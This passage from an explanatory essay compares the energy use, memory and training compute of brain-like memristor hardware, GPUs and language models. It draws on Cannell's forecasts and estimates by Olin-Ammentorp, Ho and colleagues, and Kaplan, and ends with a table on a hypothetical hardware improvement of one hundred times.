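Cannell once expected memristors to play a central part. In 2011 he wrote that they would probably have many uses and would be especially powerful for AI modeled on the cortex. Such an analog circuit would be extremely fast but useful only for AI, so ordinary computing would stay on digital chips.

When a reader asked him about the forecast 12 years later, he answered that memristors "were overhyped and crashed", though researchers were still working on them and they might yet succeed. Hardware had moved toward massive parallelism as he expected, but through GPUs. GPUs run large brain-like networks poorly because they spend so much time fetching weights, but they can train smaller networks of the type used in language models at perhaps 10,000 times the brain's speed. He credits this for GPT-4. He also said he had correctly expected text generation to be one of AI's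 first big economic uses.

Cannell's forecast emphasized speed, but he later calculated that a brain-like computer using 10 watts at the brain's pace would need about 10 megawatts at a billion steps per second. The stacked memristor array would run into the same problem at a lower speed. Its reads, converters and communication use about 160 watts at normal speed, and its 0.32 square meters of chip could shed about 320 kilowatts of heat. It could therefore run about 2,000 times faster than the middle target before overheating, if its converters could keep up.

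### Joules per word

Language models allow a more direct comparison because they now produce words, as people do. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that a person uses 6 joules per word, based on the brain's 20 watts and a conversational rate of about 200 words per minute. It compares this with public energy measurements for 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and newer GPUs, counting two tokens per word. The models typically used less energy per word than people do.

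The result depends on what the person is doing. Someone who spends eight hours writing a 1,000-word report uses 576 joules of brain energy per word. A model that writes long reasoning before it answers also uses much more energy per word of the answer. Energy per finished task, at equal quality, would be a better measure.

The models' efficiency also depends on serving many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as approximately

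**E = m + k/b**

where b is the number of requests the GPU handles together, k is the energy needed to load the weights and m is the energy that each request needs for itself. Crossbars would remove most of k but would leave the energy of converters and communication in m, so they would help much more in a robot or a personal device than in a busy data center.

AI hardware falls further short of the brain in memory and in the energy it needs for learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest of the 170 AI chips he surveyed. Training a model with 10 billion weights takes roughly 22 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

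He also estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, an efficiency that most of the 170 chips don't reach. Counting each synaptic operation as a multiplication and an addition gives 7 to 70 TOPS/W, so the H100's peak of 5.65 TOPS/W is just below this range.

If a GPU is no more efficient than the brain per operation but uses less energy per word, the language model must use fewer operations per word than the brain performs while speaking one. At the middle target of 10^15 operations per second, the brain would perform 3 × 10^14 for each spoken word. At two operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion active weights needs only 4 × 10^11 per word. This gap shows that fluent language needs far fewer than 10^15 operations per second. It doesn't prove that the brain produces language wastefully, because the brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling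 a body.

### Algorithmic progress and training compute

The computation needed for a given ability also keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests into one scale of ability, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that, each year, better algorithms let a model reach the same score with about a sixth of the training compute. At that rate, a figure for required training compute that was correct in 2022 would be about 1,300 times too high in 2026.

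These gains apply to abilities that models already have. They don't show how much computation a new ability will take the first time, and a model trained with less computation doesn't always need less computation to run.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth of AI abilities. He reports from internal figures that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high, so forecasts based on such estimates may be unreliable. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

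His figure can be compared with a 2022 prediction by Cannell, who read the trends for GPT models as suggesting that rough parity with people would take slightly more than 10^14 weights and a similar number of tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training such a model would take at least 6 × 10^28 operations, 600 times the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. With 10^26 operations, a model that used 10^14 weights for every token could train on 170 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3 was trained on in 2020. The 2026 models therefore almost certainly use far fewer weights than the brain has synapses.

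Current AI models still fall short of people at some tasks, so their smaller size doesn't settle what human-level AI needs, though it does make brain-scale size look less like a requirement. But 10^26 training operations is about 100 times what a brain would perform in 30 years at the middle target's rate. Present methods may need fewer weights than the brain but much more computation to learn.

### If memristor hardware were 100 times better

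Better memristors alone would save the stacked array at most 8 watts. The table compares the present estimate with a hypothetical machine that has a hundredth of the energy per operation, idle power and area per weight. Both machines have 10^14 weights and perform 10^15 operations per second, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Stacked array | 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 180 to 2,400 W | 1.8 to 24 W |
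| Chip area | 0.32 m² | 32 cm² |
| Electricity per hour | 2 to 24 cents | at most a quarter of a cent |
| Machines per gigawatt | 0.4 to 5.6 million | 42 to 560 million |
| Operations needed to match a person | 10^13 to 10^17 per second | unchanged |
| Ceiling from the limit method | about 10^21 FLOP/s | unchanged |
| Operations to train a model | 10^26 in recent cases | unchanged |

The improved machine could match or beat the brain's efficiency and would fit in a robot or a phone-sized device with good cooling. A power station could run 100 times as many of them. Even without the improvements, running one would cost only 24 cents an hour, so the savings would hardly matter to an employer.

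Even this machine's lowest figure, 1.8 watts, is consistent with Cannell's argument, because it is about the minimum he calculates for the brain's synapses and wires together. A machine that used 100 times less power than that would refute him, unless it worked reversibly or at much lower precision.

More efficient hardware would not change the estimates of how much computation a person's abilities require, because those come from spike counts, synapses and the performance of existing AI. It would let developers afford larger training runs, but only if it could also handle the constant rewriting that training involves. At their historical rate of doubling in efficiency every 1.57 years, digital chips would take about ten years to improve a hundredfold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability a hundredfold in about two and a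 half years.
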